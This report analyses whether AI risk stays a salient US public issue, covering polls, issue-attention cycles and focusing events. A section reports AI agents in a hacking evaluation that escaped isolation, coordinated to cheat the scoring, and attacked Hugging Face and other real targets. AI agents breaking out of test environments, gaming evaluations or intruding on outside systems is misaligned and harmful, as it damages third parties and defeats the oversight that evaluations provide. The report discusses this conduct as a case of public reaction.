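# Will AI risk remain a major public issue through the late 2020s?

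## What does it mean for AI risk to stay a salient public issue?

AI risk is the possibility of harm from artificial intelligence, including lost jobs, fraud, dangerous accidents and systems that escape human control. Catastrophic AI risk is the narrower possibility that AI causes mass deaths, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Whether AI risk will still be a major public issue at the end of 2029 depends on unforeseeable events and on what counts as a major issue. Depending on the definition, American polls from 2026 can support almost any figure for public concern between 1% and 80%.

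Public attention to AI risk has come in waves. In 2014 and 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk issued public warnings, and thousands of people signed an open letter on AI safety. The next wave followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023, a letter asked laboratories to pause for six months, the heads of leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement on extinction, and Bletchley Park in England hosted an international summit. In the wave of 2025 and 2026, AI became an election issue. Boston 25 News reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown by the autumn of 2026. CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that winning candidates in Ohio and Texas had campaigned on data centers, which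 house the computers that run AI.

### Worry, weight and coverage

Salience is how much weight people give an issue relative to others, whereas concern is how worried they say they are when asked about it directly.

A bookkeeper in Ohio might expect AI to take her job within five years and think it could later do something far worse. She would tell a pollster that she is very worried, but in November she would vote for whichever candidate she trusts on grocery prices and hospital bills, regardless of their views on AI. Her concern about AI is high, but its salience in her vote is close to zero. The two are consistent because she has only one vote and ranks three other issues above AI.

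Some people worry about AI but think they can't do anything about it. Boston 25 News carried comments from Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, alongside a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Theusch can picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He said of AI's course, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In the same poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. That figure measures concern, but it doesn't show how many of them would change their vote over AI.

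For decades, Americans have broadly agreed on protecting the environment, often without paying the issue much attention. Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* described large majorities in every social group as deeply committed to a healthy environment while most Americans had turned their attention elsewhere. Bosso and Guber described how environmentalists struggle to turn such agreement into support for particular candidates.

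Media attention, the volume of coverage, is a third quantity. It is the easiest to count and the quickest to change. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quoted the political scientist Danny Hayes, who described the usual pattern. A dramatic event sets off a surge of coverage, which then falls unless new events keep journalists interested. Hayes thought the public's concerns moved on as well. That may be right for most issues, but anyone who measures salience by counting headlines is assuming it rather than checking it against surveys.

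### Three ways to ask

The open question asks people to answer without a list of options. George Gallup devised the best-known version in the 1930s, and Gallup (2026) still asks it: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In September 2026, 1% of answers in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table fell under "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI. For AI to be counted there, people have to think of it unprompted and consider it a more important problem than inflation, immigration or the government.

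Poll results also depend on coding, the step at which the pollster sorts answers into categories. Shin (2025), in *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, counted exactly matching terms in the answers to a similar open question. "Inflation" came first in every round from October 2023 to May 2025, but only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents named it. Over the same months, Gallup, which adds up all the economic answers, found that between 30% and 44% named an economic problem. A pollster might code "AI is taking our jobs" under technology or under unemployment, and a few such decisions can noticeably change an AI total of only 1%.

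When a poll lists the issues, respondents don't have to recall them. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) gave voters a list of sixteen issues, including AI, and asked which was the biggest and which was the second biggest. One percent put AI first, and 4% put it first or second. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) used the same sixteen issues and found 2% and 4%. If people failed to name AI in Gallup's poll only because they didn't think of it, many more should have chosen it from a list, but few did.

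Allowing more answers raises the share of people who mention an issue. In December 2025, AP-NORC's *2026: The public's priorities and expectations* (2025) let people name up to five priorities for the government, and 44% mentioned immigration. Gallup's figure for immigration that month was 19%. The two questions differ in other ways too, but the number of answers allowed probably explains most of the gap. A survey that allows three or five answers could well put AI near 10% without any change in public opinion.

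Other polls ask respondents to rate the importance of each issue separately. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, far above Gallup's figure. But respondents can call AI very important without rating health care any lower. Adding up Pew's percentages for all sixteen issues shows that the average voter called about eight of them very important, and AI ranked eleventh. Questions about AI alone get even higher numbers. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (May 2026), 77% called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

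The same 100 voters might produce all of these numbers on the same day. Forty-four would call AI very important, along with many other issues, but four would choose it if they could pick only two issues, and one or two would if they could pick only one.

Ratings have also been a poor guide to behavior. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) examined importance questions from American election surveys of 1979 and 1980. It found no sign that voters judging candidates gave more weight to the issues they called important, although in theory they should. The result is old and comes from one set of questions, but it is a reason for caution with the 2026 exit poll in which, according to CBS News, over half of voters called data centers a major factor. Ratings are better for tracking an issue over time or seeing where it ranks than for estimating how many votes it moves.

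### What "most important problem" measures

When people answer the open question by naming a most important problem, their answers combine how much an issue matters to them with how badly it is going, and better coding would not fix this flaw. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien described it in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, a 2003 working paper later published in *Electoral Studies* (2005). He treats an "important problem" as the product of the two, so the *most* important problem is the issue with the largest product. People who live in peace care about it a great deal, but few of them would name it as a problem.

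Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter gives the economy an importance of 0.9 and AI an importance of 0.5, on a scale that runs to 1. In a good year, she rates the economy as a problem of 0.3 and AI as a problem of 0.8. Multiplying the two ratings gives 0.27 for the economy and 0.40 for AI, so she names AI. If prices then jump and the economy becomes a problem of 0.7, its product rises to 0.63 and she names the economy instead, even though she considers AI just as important and just as dangerous as before.

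Gallup's figures move this way. In February 2009, during a financial crisis, 86% of Americans named an economic problem, compared with 10% in January 2020, though they surely still cared about their incomes. *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026) reported that immigration went from 19% in December 2025 to 10% in January and 20% in February, too quickly for people's values to have changed and changed back.

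Wlezien also estimated the size of the effect, using Gallup's yearly figures from 1973 to 2000. He used two rough measures of how things were going, an index of leading economic indicators and net dislike of Russia among Americans. Together they accounted for about 73% of the variation in economic answers, just under 60% of the variation in foreign-policy answers, and about 68% of the variation in all other answers, the category that would include AI. When the economy worsened, economic answers gained roughly what the other categories lost. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 28 yearly readings, and the Russia question stopped in 1994, so Wlezien had to carry its last value forward. But even if the true share were half as large, a good part of any rise or fall in mentions of AI would have nothing to do with AI.

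Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not help much. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared answers to the two questions, found them strikingly similar, and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) described a further ambiguity: some people name the issue that matters most to them, and others name whatever they think is at the top of the national agenda. In the 2005 British campaign, some people mentioned prominent issues they did not know much about. A burst of AI headlines could similarly raise the share of people who name AI.

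Answers to the open question are weak evidence of whether people care about AI, but better evidence of whether AI is on the public agenda, the small set of issues that the public treats as most pressing at a given time. Good Authority, a political science site, gives the example of an economic crisis that takes immigration off voters' minds although nothing about immigration has improved. That drop would mislead a study of how important voters think immigration is, but it is a real loss of salience, because salience is relative by definition. For the same reason, a fall in the share of people who name AI during a recession does not prove that they have got used to it, and a rise in calm years does not prove that they are alarmed.

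### Peaks and baselines

Sustained salience means a higher baseline, which is the level attention returns to between events. A high peak in attention does not guarantee a higher baseline. In Research!America's survey series *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues* (2026), people choose the country's three most serious issues. The share choosing COVID-19 fell from 52% in 2022 to 20% a year later and 3% by 2026.

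A usable test is whether attention to AI risk stays above its earlier level for a year without a new trigger. The test compares average responses to one poll question, with fixed wording, in the year before a wave of attention and the year after the wave's last big event. Triggers, such as a serious accident or a startling new model, have to be defined in advance. Otherwise, anyone whose prediction fails can look for an event to explain the failure away.

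The percentages also have to be large enough to interpret. A move from 1% to 2% between two polls of 1,000 people could still be due to chance, and Gallup rounds to whole percentages. Pooling twelve monthly polls of that size cuts the margin of error to about a fifth of a percentage point. The open question can therefore give some indication of how AI's baseline changes from year to year, but very little of how it changes from month to month.

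The usual explanation for why public attention fades is the "issue-attention cycle", which the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and down with ecology* (1972). In the first stage, the problem exists but alarms only experts and interest groups. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that a fix is near. In the third, people learn what the fix would cost and who benefits from leaving things alone. In the fourth, they grow discouraged, threatened or bored, and in the fifth, the issue enters a "twilight realm" of occasional revivals. Downs did not think every issue follows this cycle. Those that do mostly hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack lasting drama.

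Public attention to AI risk could follow one of two patterns. In the first, it rises and falls in waves, returning each time to the same low level. The environmental writer Donella Meadows thought the press treated everything like this, and said she had watched it "grind through two full turns on the environment". In the second, the baseline rises because each wave leaves something behind. People usually cite Downs for the first pattern, but his article also describes the second. He wrote that issues that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention on average afterwards than issues the public has yet to discover, partly because the agencies and programs set up at the peak survive. Consistent with this, Peters and Hogwood (1985) reported that government organizations are most active in a field during or just after the peak of public concern. COVID-19 fits Downs's "almost always"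 poorly, since it was at 3% after three years of upheaval.

Peaks in attention would occur whether attention is cycling or its baseline is rising, so the two are better distinguished by comparing troughs, the lowest readings between waves, on the same question each time. If the trough after the 2025–26 wave is no higher than the one after 2023, attention is cycling. If it is higher, and stays higher when coverage drops and the economy is neither booming nor collapsing, the baseline has risen. However, there may be no quiet year in which to measure a trough. If incidents and new models arrive every few months, the readings could stay high throughout and look like a raised baseline when they are really a series of closely spaced peaks. One way to tell is to compare months by how much time has passed since the last such event. If attention drops within weeks of each event and recovers only with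 the next, it still depends on events and would fall if they stopped.

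## How salient is AI risk at the end of 2026?

In late 2026, most American voters worried about AI, but hardly any considered it their top issue. About 1% of people chose AI when pollsters made them pick a single issue. Asked directly about AI and data centers, more than half of midterm voters said these had been at least a major factor in their vote, and both figures are probably accurate.

### The one percent

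Gallup's table has no category for AI. The closest one, technology, stood at 1% in April 2026, under 0.5% in May, June and July, and 1% again in August and September. The return to 1% could easily be chance rather than the start of a rise.

Gallup (2026) reported a margin of error of ±4 points for its July poll of 1,200 adults. That margin applies to an answer that about half the sample gives, and rarer answers have a smaller one. In a simple random sample of n people, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an answer that 1% of 1,000 people give, the standard error is 0.31 points and the 95% margin is about ±0.6 points.

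Gallup's polls are less precise than that, because Gallup weights its respondents to match the population. A simple random sample of 1,200 would have a maximum margin of ±2.8 points. Gallup's is ±4, which implies that weighting roughly doubles the variance, so 1,000 interviews carry about as much information as 500 from a simple random sample. The margin on a 1% answer then grows to about ±0.9 points, though the formula is unreliable near zero. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small percentages, gives a range of 0.4% to 2.3% for the true share.

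Rounding also makes the readings harder to interpret. In a sample of 1,000, one or two respondents can move a reading from below 0.5% to 1%. If exactly 0.5% of Americans would have named technology in every month of 2026, Gallup would have printed 1% in a little under half of its polls and a lower figure in the rest. It printed 1% three times out of nine from January to September, as one would expect if nothing had changed all year. The share would have to rise from 0.5% to about 2% in a single month for the change to stand out from sampling noise.

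Gallup probably counted few answers about AI under other categories. Unemployment, which may include some fears about AI, was also at 1% in September. Even if all those answers were about AI, the combined figure would be around 2%. Gallup also lets people name more than one problem, and September's answers added up to 133%, so people who named prices or the government first could still have named AI second.

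A poll taken after the November election produced the same number. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quoted Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who said at a *Newsweek* webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" in his firm's results. The word "option" suggests that respondents chose from a list. If data centers or electricity prices were separate options, either could have drawn answers away from AI. Buchanan's remark in a panel discussion is also weaker evidence than a published table with the question's wording and sample size.

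The poll's size is a smaller worry. Cygnal's *Poll* (2026), the firm's regular monthly survey for August, covered 1,500 likely voters. If the post-election sample was similar, 1% would be about 15 people, and the true figure would still be very low. An issue can worsen voters' mood or decide a local ballot measure without being the main reason they choose a candidate for Congress. That may explain why the August release listed data centers among the forces shaping the midterm electorate, despite the last-place result in November.

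Senior congressional staff expected AI to rank low among voters' concerns in the 2026 midterms. In Punchbowl News' survey of them, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% predicted that AI or data centers would be among voters' three most important issues, and 93% predicted that inflation would. The staff may have been repeating polls they had read, but their answers suggest that in the spring of 2026 few congressional offices thought they would win or lose seats over AI.

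Voters had noticed AI, but exposure alone did not determine how important they considered an issue. In June, Narrative Strategies (2026), a communications firm, asked 1,033 registered voters how much they had recently seen, read or heard about several topics. Forty-eight percent had come across "a lot" about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs. But when Pew Research Center asked voters which issues were very important to them, 68% said health care was, compared with 44% for AI.

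### Why over half of voters called AI a major factor

In the Voter Poll, about 80,000 people who voted in the November midterms rated how much various issues mattered to their vote. Twenty-three percent called AI and data centers crucial, and another 33% called them a major factor. Sampling error is well under one point with a sample that large, so it cannot explain the gap between these figures and 1%.

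EPIC's *Tech Insider*, a news item from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, soon gave the two percentages as a single figure in the headline "56% Cite AI in Vote". The sum is right, but "cite" suggests that voters brought up AI themselves, when they were responding to a prompt. More than half of the 56% also chose the weaker answer when they could have called AI crucial.

About 90% of voters gave the cost of living one of the top two ratings, and about 90% did the same for government corruption. Since 90% and the 56% who called AI crucial or major add up to 146%, at least 46% of all voters must have rated both AI and the cost of living that highly. That is at least four in five of the voters who gave AI a top-two rating. On a question like Cygnal's, they have to choose between the two, and very few choose AI. When voters in the exit poll described by CBS News (2026) had to pick one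 issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

Other issues show gaps just as wide. In Pew's survey, 62% of voters called education very important and 45% said the same of gun policy, but in September only 1% of adults named education in Gallup's open question and fewer than 0.5% named guns. The gap also appears when Gallup asks both questions. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that in October 50% of registered voters called health care extremely important to their vote and 29% said the same of climate change. A month earlier, 3% of adults had named health care as the country's most important problem and 1% had named climate change. So the gap between AI's ratings and its 1% is not evidence that people exaggerate their interest in AI more than in other issues.

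Open-ended questions also divide answers among many issues. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reported that government ethics came second in an open-ended Pew question about the election, though only 9% of voters named it. By comparison, an issue at 1% is still minor, but it is closer to the top few than one might expect from the ratings.

Ratings of AI also vary between polls. In an October AP-NORC poll, about four in ten voters wanted Congress to make new laws regulating AI a high priority, while about eight in ten wanted the same for lowering the cost of living, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. The AI figure is close to Pew's 44%. The Voter Poll's 56% is higher, perhaps because "major factor" is an easier standard to meet than "very important", or because its question covered data centers as well as AI.

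The second explanation is plausible because data centers are unpopular. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building them nearby, and only 8% liked such leaders. Mills reported that voters had sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Some of the objections have little to do with what AI systems do, such as the complaints about electricity bills and water use that Mills listed. Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. The law professor Nathaniel Persily thought broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw the data centers. The result doesn't distinguish between a homeowner angry about her power bill and a programmer afraid of losing control of AI, since both could have answered "crucial".

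In Pew's survey, 54% of voters backing Democratic candidates called AI very important, against 34% of those backing Republicans. Adding up Pew's percentages shows that Democratic voters also called more issues very important overall, about nine of the sixteen on average, compared with about seven for Republican voters. If Republican voters had used the top rating as often, their figure for AI would have been nearer 44%, which would halve the gap. This correction is rough, since Pew's list included subjects, such as investigations of the Trump administration, that were bound to matter more to Democrats.

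### Concern has grown

Polls that repeat the same question show a clearer trend in concern than in salience. In December 2025, Fox News found that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. The poll had a margin of error of ±3 points. If the earlier poll had about the same margin, the margin on the change is a little over 4 points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. Worry rose 13 points among voters under 30 and among liberals, and 11 points among independents. These groups' samples are much smaller, so their ranking is less certain than the overall increase.

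Workers also became more anxious about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. Gallup's question is about technology in general, but it is more personal than Fox News's, and far fewer people said yes to it.

The same difference between personal and general harm appeared in April 2026, when Fox News asked voters whether AI was helping or hurting in several areas. Fifty-six percent said it was hurting job creation in the United States and 63% said it was hurting privacy, but only 30% said it was hurting their own lives, and 43% said it made no difference to them. This gap could explain why so few voters put AI ahead of prices, which they face every week. But that is an inference from the overall percentages, and testing it would require checking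 whether people who report personal harm rank AI higher.

Voters worried about AI also had no obvious party to vote for. When Fox News asked which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. So concern about AI can keep rising without a larger share of people basing their vote on it.

The April poll did not repeat the December question, so it cannot extend the December trend. It found that 54% of voters had an unfavorable opinion of AI, but people can dislike AI without being very worried about it, or enjoy using it and still be alarmed. The difference between 63% in December and 54% in April therefore does not show a 9-point fall in concern.

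### What the numbers can support

Gallup's question is good evidence that AI was not on the public agenda in 2026, and it gives a rough baseline for later years. Three readings that round to 1% and six below 0.5% put the average for January to September between about 0.2% and 0.8%. An average of 2% in 2028 or 2029 would be a real but small increase, while a rise from 0.4% to 0.6% would not be detectable. Cygnal's figure supports the claim that few people voted mainly on AI, but it is a poor baseline for a trend because the question wasn't published.

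The Pew and Voter Poll ratings support the claim that AI had become one of many considerations for a large part of the electorate. A campaign would be wrong to treat the 56% as ready to switch parties. The Fox News series is evidence that worry increased between 2023 and 2025, but not that AI became more important to voters relative to other issues.

High ratings can also be short-lived. In June 2022, soon after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of voters rated gun policy extremely important to their vote, level with the economy. By October, after Congress had passed a new gun law, Gallup (2022) found that the figure had dropped 17 points. The 2026 ratings of AI come from an election season when candidates were campaigning on data centers and some voters had them on the ballot, so they may be closer to a peak than to a baseline. Asking the same questions in 2027,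 when there is no national campaign, would better show how much of that attention lasts.

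## Which AI incidents could produce lasting public concern?

The number of victims doesn't seem to determine how long a disaster matters. Voters' interest in gun policy faded within months of the Uvalde shooting, which killed nineteen children and two teachers. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 killed wildlife rather than people, yet American law on oil tankers has been stricter ever since. Political scientists have studied what determines how long a disaster matters, and their findings offer a rough way to judge AI incidents, including hypothetical ones.

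### Why some disasters change politics and others fade

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that draws government attention to a neglected problem. Thomas Birkland tightened the definition in 1997 so that researchers could measure such events. In his version, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or shows that worse harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. An explosion at a refinery fits this definition, but a slow rise in asthma among the refinery's neighbors does not, even if it hurts more people. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

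In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. One important difference was whether anyone had organized around the problem before disaster struck. Environmental groups had campaigned against the oil industry for years, so a spill gave them evidence for demands they had already written. A smaller group of seismologists and engineers wanted money for earthquake research and better building rules. Hardly anyone had organized around hurricanes, and after a storm Congress tended to discuss relief payments instead of ways to limit the damage from the next one.

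Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated discussion in their field, and that organized groups often tried to expand or contain the issue afterwards. For example, after a tanker runs aground, environmentalists want a debate about tanker design, while the shipping company would rather discuss one captain's mistake.

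Most disasters bring a burst of bad news and official attention without much policy change. According to DeLeo and colleagues, a single event seldom creates an opening for new policy, but repeated experience with the same problem can. The opening is also short, lasting only while the public and the media are paying attention. School shootings attract enormous attention but rarely change the law, because each side argues for its own account of the cause. The Uvalde shooting did lead to a new law, and voters may have lost interest partly because they believed the law had dealt with the problem.

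The Exxon Valdez spill had more lasting effects. DeLeo and colleagues describe how it ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which changed how the country prevents and responds to spills. The attacks of September 11, 2001 similarly changed airport security worldwide. Both events produced lasting policy, which is easier to document than lasting concern. The 1990 law still requires tankers to have double hulls, although few Americans now think about tankers. Birkland's theory therefore explains more about what governments do after a disaster than about how voters rank issues years later.

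The theory also fits some harms poorly. COVID-19 spread over months, struck everywhere and did not surprise experts, so DeLeo and colleagues concluded that it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, despite its huge effect on Congress and the press. They add that evidence of harm can build up fast enough to put a problem on the agenda much as a sudden disaster would, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014. A long run of small AI incidents might have the same effect even if none of them was a disaster by itself.

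### What an AI incident would need

Six features of an AI incident could help make public concern last. They are inferred from this research, but Birkland did not draw up the list and nobody has tested it on AI. Harm to identifiable victims in a known community gives people someone to sympathize with, and gives reporters and committees someone to hear from. Clear attribution to AI matters because the accepted cause determines which remedies people discuss. A responsible party gives campaigners a target. Vivid images turn an event into what Kingdon called a powerful symbol. Repetition makes an event harder to dismiss as a freak accident. Groups that are ready to use the event can keep it in the news after reporters move on.

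Some of these features conflict with Birkland's definition. He defines focusing events as rare, but it usually takes repeated events to create an opening for policy. Incidents probably have the most effect when they are far enough apart for each to be news and similar enough for people to see them as one problem. If incidents happened every week, people could stop paying attention to them.

Another difficulty is that many people already expect AI incidents. DeLeo and colleagues report that events have more influence when officials can claim that nobody saw them coming, because officials can then blame chance and act without admitting neglect. AI researchers have issued public warnings for years, so officials would find that claim hard to make. In October 2025, Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* reported that nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat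 likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Such an attack would still shock Americans, but it would fit what most of them already believed.

The table applies the features to five kinds of incident. The entries are judgments about typical cases, and a particular incident could easily differ.

| Incident | Victims and images | Attribution to AI | Who would be blamed | Repetition | Groups ready to use it |
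|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly infrastructure failure, such as a long blackout | Named victims; dark hospitals and stranded families | Disputed, since old equipment, staff or hackers could also be at fault | The utility first, then the AI supplier | Rare | Few that work on both AI and infrastructure |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Many victims; frightening images | Hard to prove how much the AI contributed | The attacker first, then the AI company | Very rare | Biosecurity and AI safety groups |
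| An agent acting outside its limits | Usually companies; almost no images | Clear if records survive | The developer | Frequent in 2026 | AI safety groups |
| Financial crash | Millions of people with losses, few of them identifiable | Weak, since crashes have several causes | Banks, traders and the government | Rare | Consumer groups, mostly focused on banks |
| Harm to children | Named children and parents who can speak for them | Fairly clear if conversations survive | The company that runs the product | Frequent, in separate cases | Parents' and child-safety groups |

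Harm to children is the kind of incident best suited to producing lasting concern. Each case involves a family, a product and usually a written record, and new cases can appear for years without any one of them being a national disaster. In March 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 79% of Americans worried about technology's effect on children's development. That question covered all technology, so the figure includes people who were thinking of phones and social media. Lawmakers might well treat chatbots as part of the older argument about screens. Concern could then last for years but stay focused on child safety, with little attention to the other risks of AI.

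A biological attack planned with a chatbot's help would probably cause the greatest alarm. Birkland (2009) wrote that mass-casualty attacks and disasters create political pressure to "do something". The government's response would depend on which cause seemed most obvious. After September 11, much of the response went into securing airports and planes, the route the attackers had used. After a biological attack, Congress might tighten controls on laboratories and genetic material, and pursue the people responsible, before it turned to the chatbot. The AI company would face much more pressure if investigators could show that the attackers would have failed without AI.

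An infrastructure failure could also be hard to attribute to AI, but for a different reason. Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid misreads a fault during a cold spell, a control-room operator accepts its advice, and forty people die in the resulting blackout. The utility would blame the software, and the software's supplier would blame the operator. An inquiry might take a year or more to settle this, and by then most people would have stopped following the story. A second blackout involving the same software would make the supplier's account much less believable.

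A financial crash would be the incident least likely to produce lasting concern about AI in particular. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour. Investigators described how automated traders reacted to a large sell order, but the episode made little impression outside finance. A longer crash would hurt far more people, but they would tell pollsters they were worried about the economy rather than AI.

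### The attack on Hugging Face

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, acted outside their limits. The publisher, a careers nonprofit, regards loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem, but its account draws on OpenAI's report and an independent investigation. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and had accidentally made about a third of the tasks impossible. Agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents believed Hugging Face held information that would help them fool the test's scoring system.

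Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not notice until July 19, when other agents broke into its own computers, and confirmed that it was responsible two days later. The attack caused no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers.

Other organizations then looked through their own records. On July 30, the AI company Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had left a test environment and intruded on real companies. It attributed these to a setup error by an outside evaluator. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unauthorized actions against real targets in its own tests. In September, independent researchers showed that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki before the July attack, and OpenAI confirmed an earlier attack on a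 software service. Other reports described agents attacking a gym's booking site and an Australian government health site.

Politicians and people in the industry reacted strongly to the attack. By 80,000 Hours' count, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to slow AI development. Thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI a list of questions, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and cited the attack as a reason. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described the attack as already one of the most consequential shocks in the history of AI.

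The attack met only part of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and revealed that worse harm was possible, but its direct victim was a technology company, and television had no footage to show. The public also learned about it gradually. The first announcement did not name OpenAI, and the fullest accounts appeared six weeks after the attack ended. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that some security experts had thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to force politicians to act. The 1979 partial meltdown at that Pennsylvania nuclear plant, like the attack on Hugging Face, caused no immediate deaths. Unlike the attack, it led tens of thousands of people to flee their homes, and an anti-nuclear movement was ready to speak for them.

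### How the public reacted

The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in October 2026. Among the 3,526 registered voters in the sample, 62% thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Roughly the same share had thought so in August 2025, eleven months before the attack.

Each poll had a margin of error of about 2 points, so together they could have detected a change of more than about 3 points. On another question, opposition to letting AI choose the targets of military strikes rose from 49% to 57% of voters over those fourteen months. The belief that AI could threaten humankind did not change noticeably, even though the same period included public resignations, calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies, and an election campaign.

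Opinion on this question may already have been settled. People had seen AI escape human control in films long before it happened at OpenAI. Those who already believed it could happen had no reason to change their answer, and skeptics could point out that nobody had been hurt.

The figure might also be near a practical ceiling, because the 38% of voters who had not agreed may include many whom no minor incident would persuade. Other polls give reason to doubt that 62% is the limit. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival. The wording was different, though, and people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

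The word "could" is a more basic limitation, because a voter who put the chance of disaster at 1% in 2025 and at 20% a year later would have given the same answer both times. Questions with a stricter standard get much lower figures. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. One of these stricter questions would have been a better test of the attack's effect if it had also been asked in 2025.

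Belief in the danger could also have jumped in late July and fallen back by October, and two polls more than a year apart would miss the change. YouGov (2026) polled Americans from July 25 to 27, days after OpenAI's admission, and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Without a poll from early July for comparison, that figure doesn't show whether there was a jump.

Monthly figures are only weak evidence of growing unease. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society in September, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question began in March. With 1,277 respondents, a 3-point change could be due to chance. The poll also found that 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

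A longer series from YouGov suggests that opinion is not settled. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* reported that the figure in a YouGov survey had fallen to 36% by late 2024. The 10-point fall is far too large to be sampling error, although the other questions in each survey may have influenced the answers. YouGov (2025) then recorded a rise after March 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, and 80,000 Hours put the figure at half of Americans in September 2026.

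Most of the increase since 2023 was among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their change alone would add nearly 5 points to the national figure, roughly the whole increase. An incident that frightened the general public should have raised concern among conservatives too. Another YouGov report from that month, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found a similar divide: 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

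The YouGov and Reuters/Ipsos results are compatible, because someone can believe for years that AI could escape control before starting to worry about it. YouGov's low point also came before Reuters/Ipsos first asked its question.

Neither series measures salience, because neither compares AI with other issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken before the attack. In it, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and ranked AI that highly. That is roughly one in fourteen of the people who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Allowing for rounding, voters who expected extinction were hardly more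 likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue. Even if the attack had raised the 62% to 75%, AI might not have moved in voters' priorities.

### Would a warning shot change politics?

People who work on AI safety often use "warning shot" to mean an incident that exposes a serious danger while there is still time to respond. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the 1957 launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik as an example. The essay argues that Americans already knew about Soviet science, but the launch made them see its significance, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. On this view, governments respond more to shocks than to forecasts, so a frightening AI incident could prompt action that years of reports on AI risk have not.

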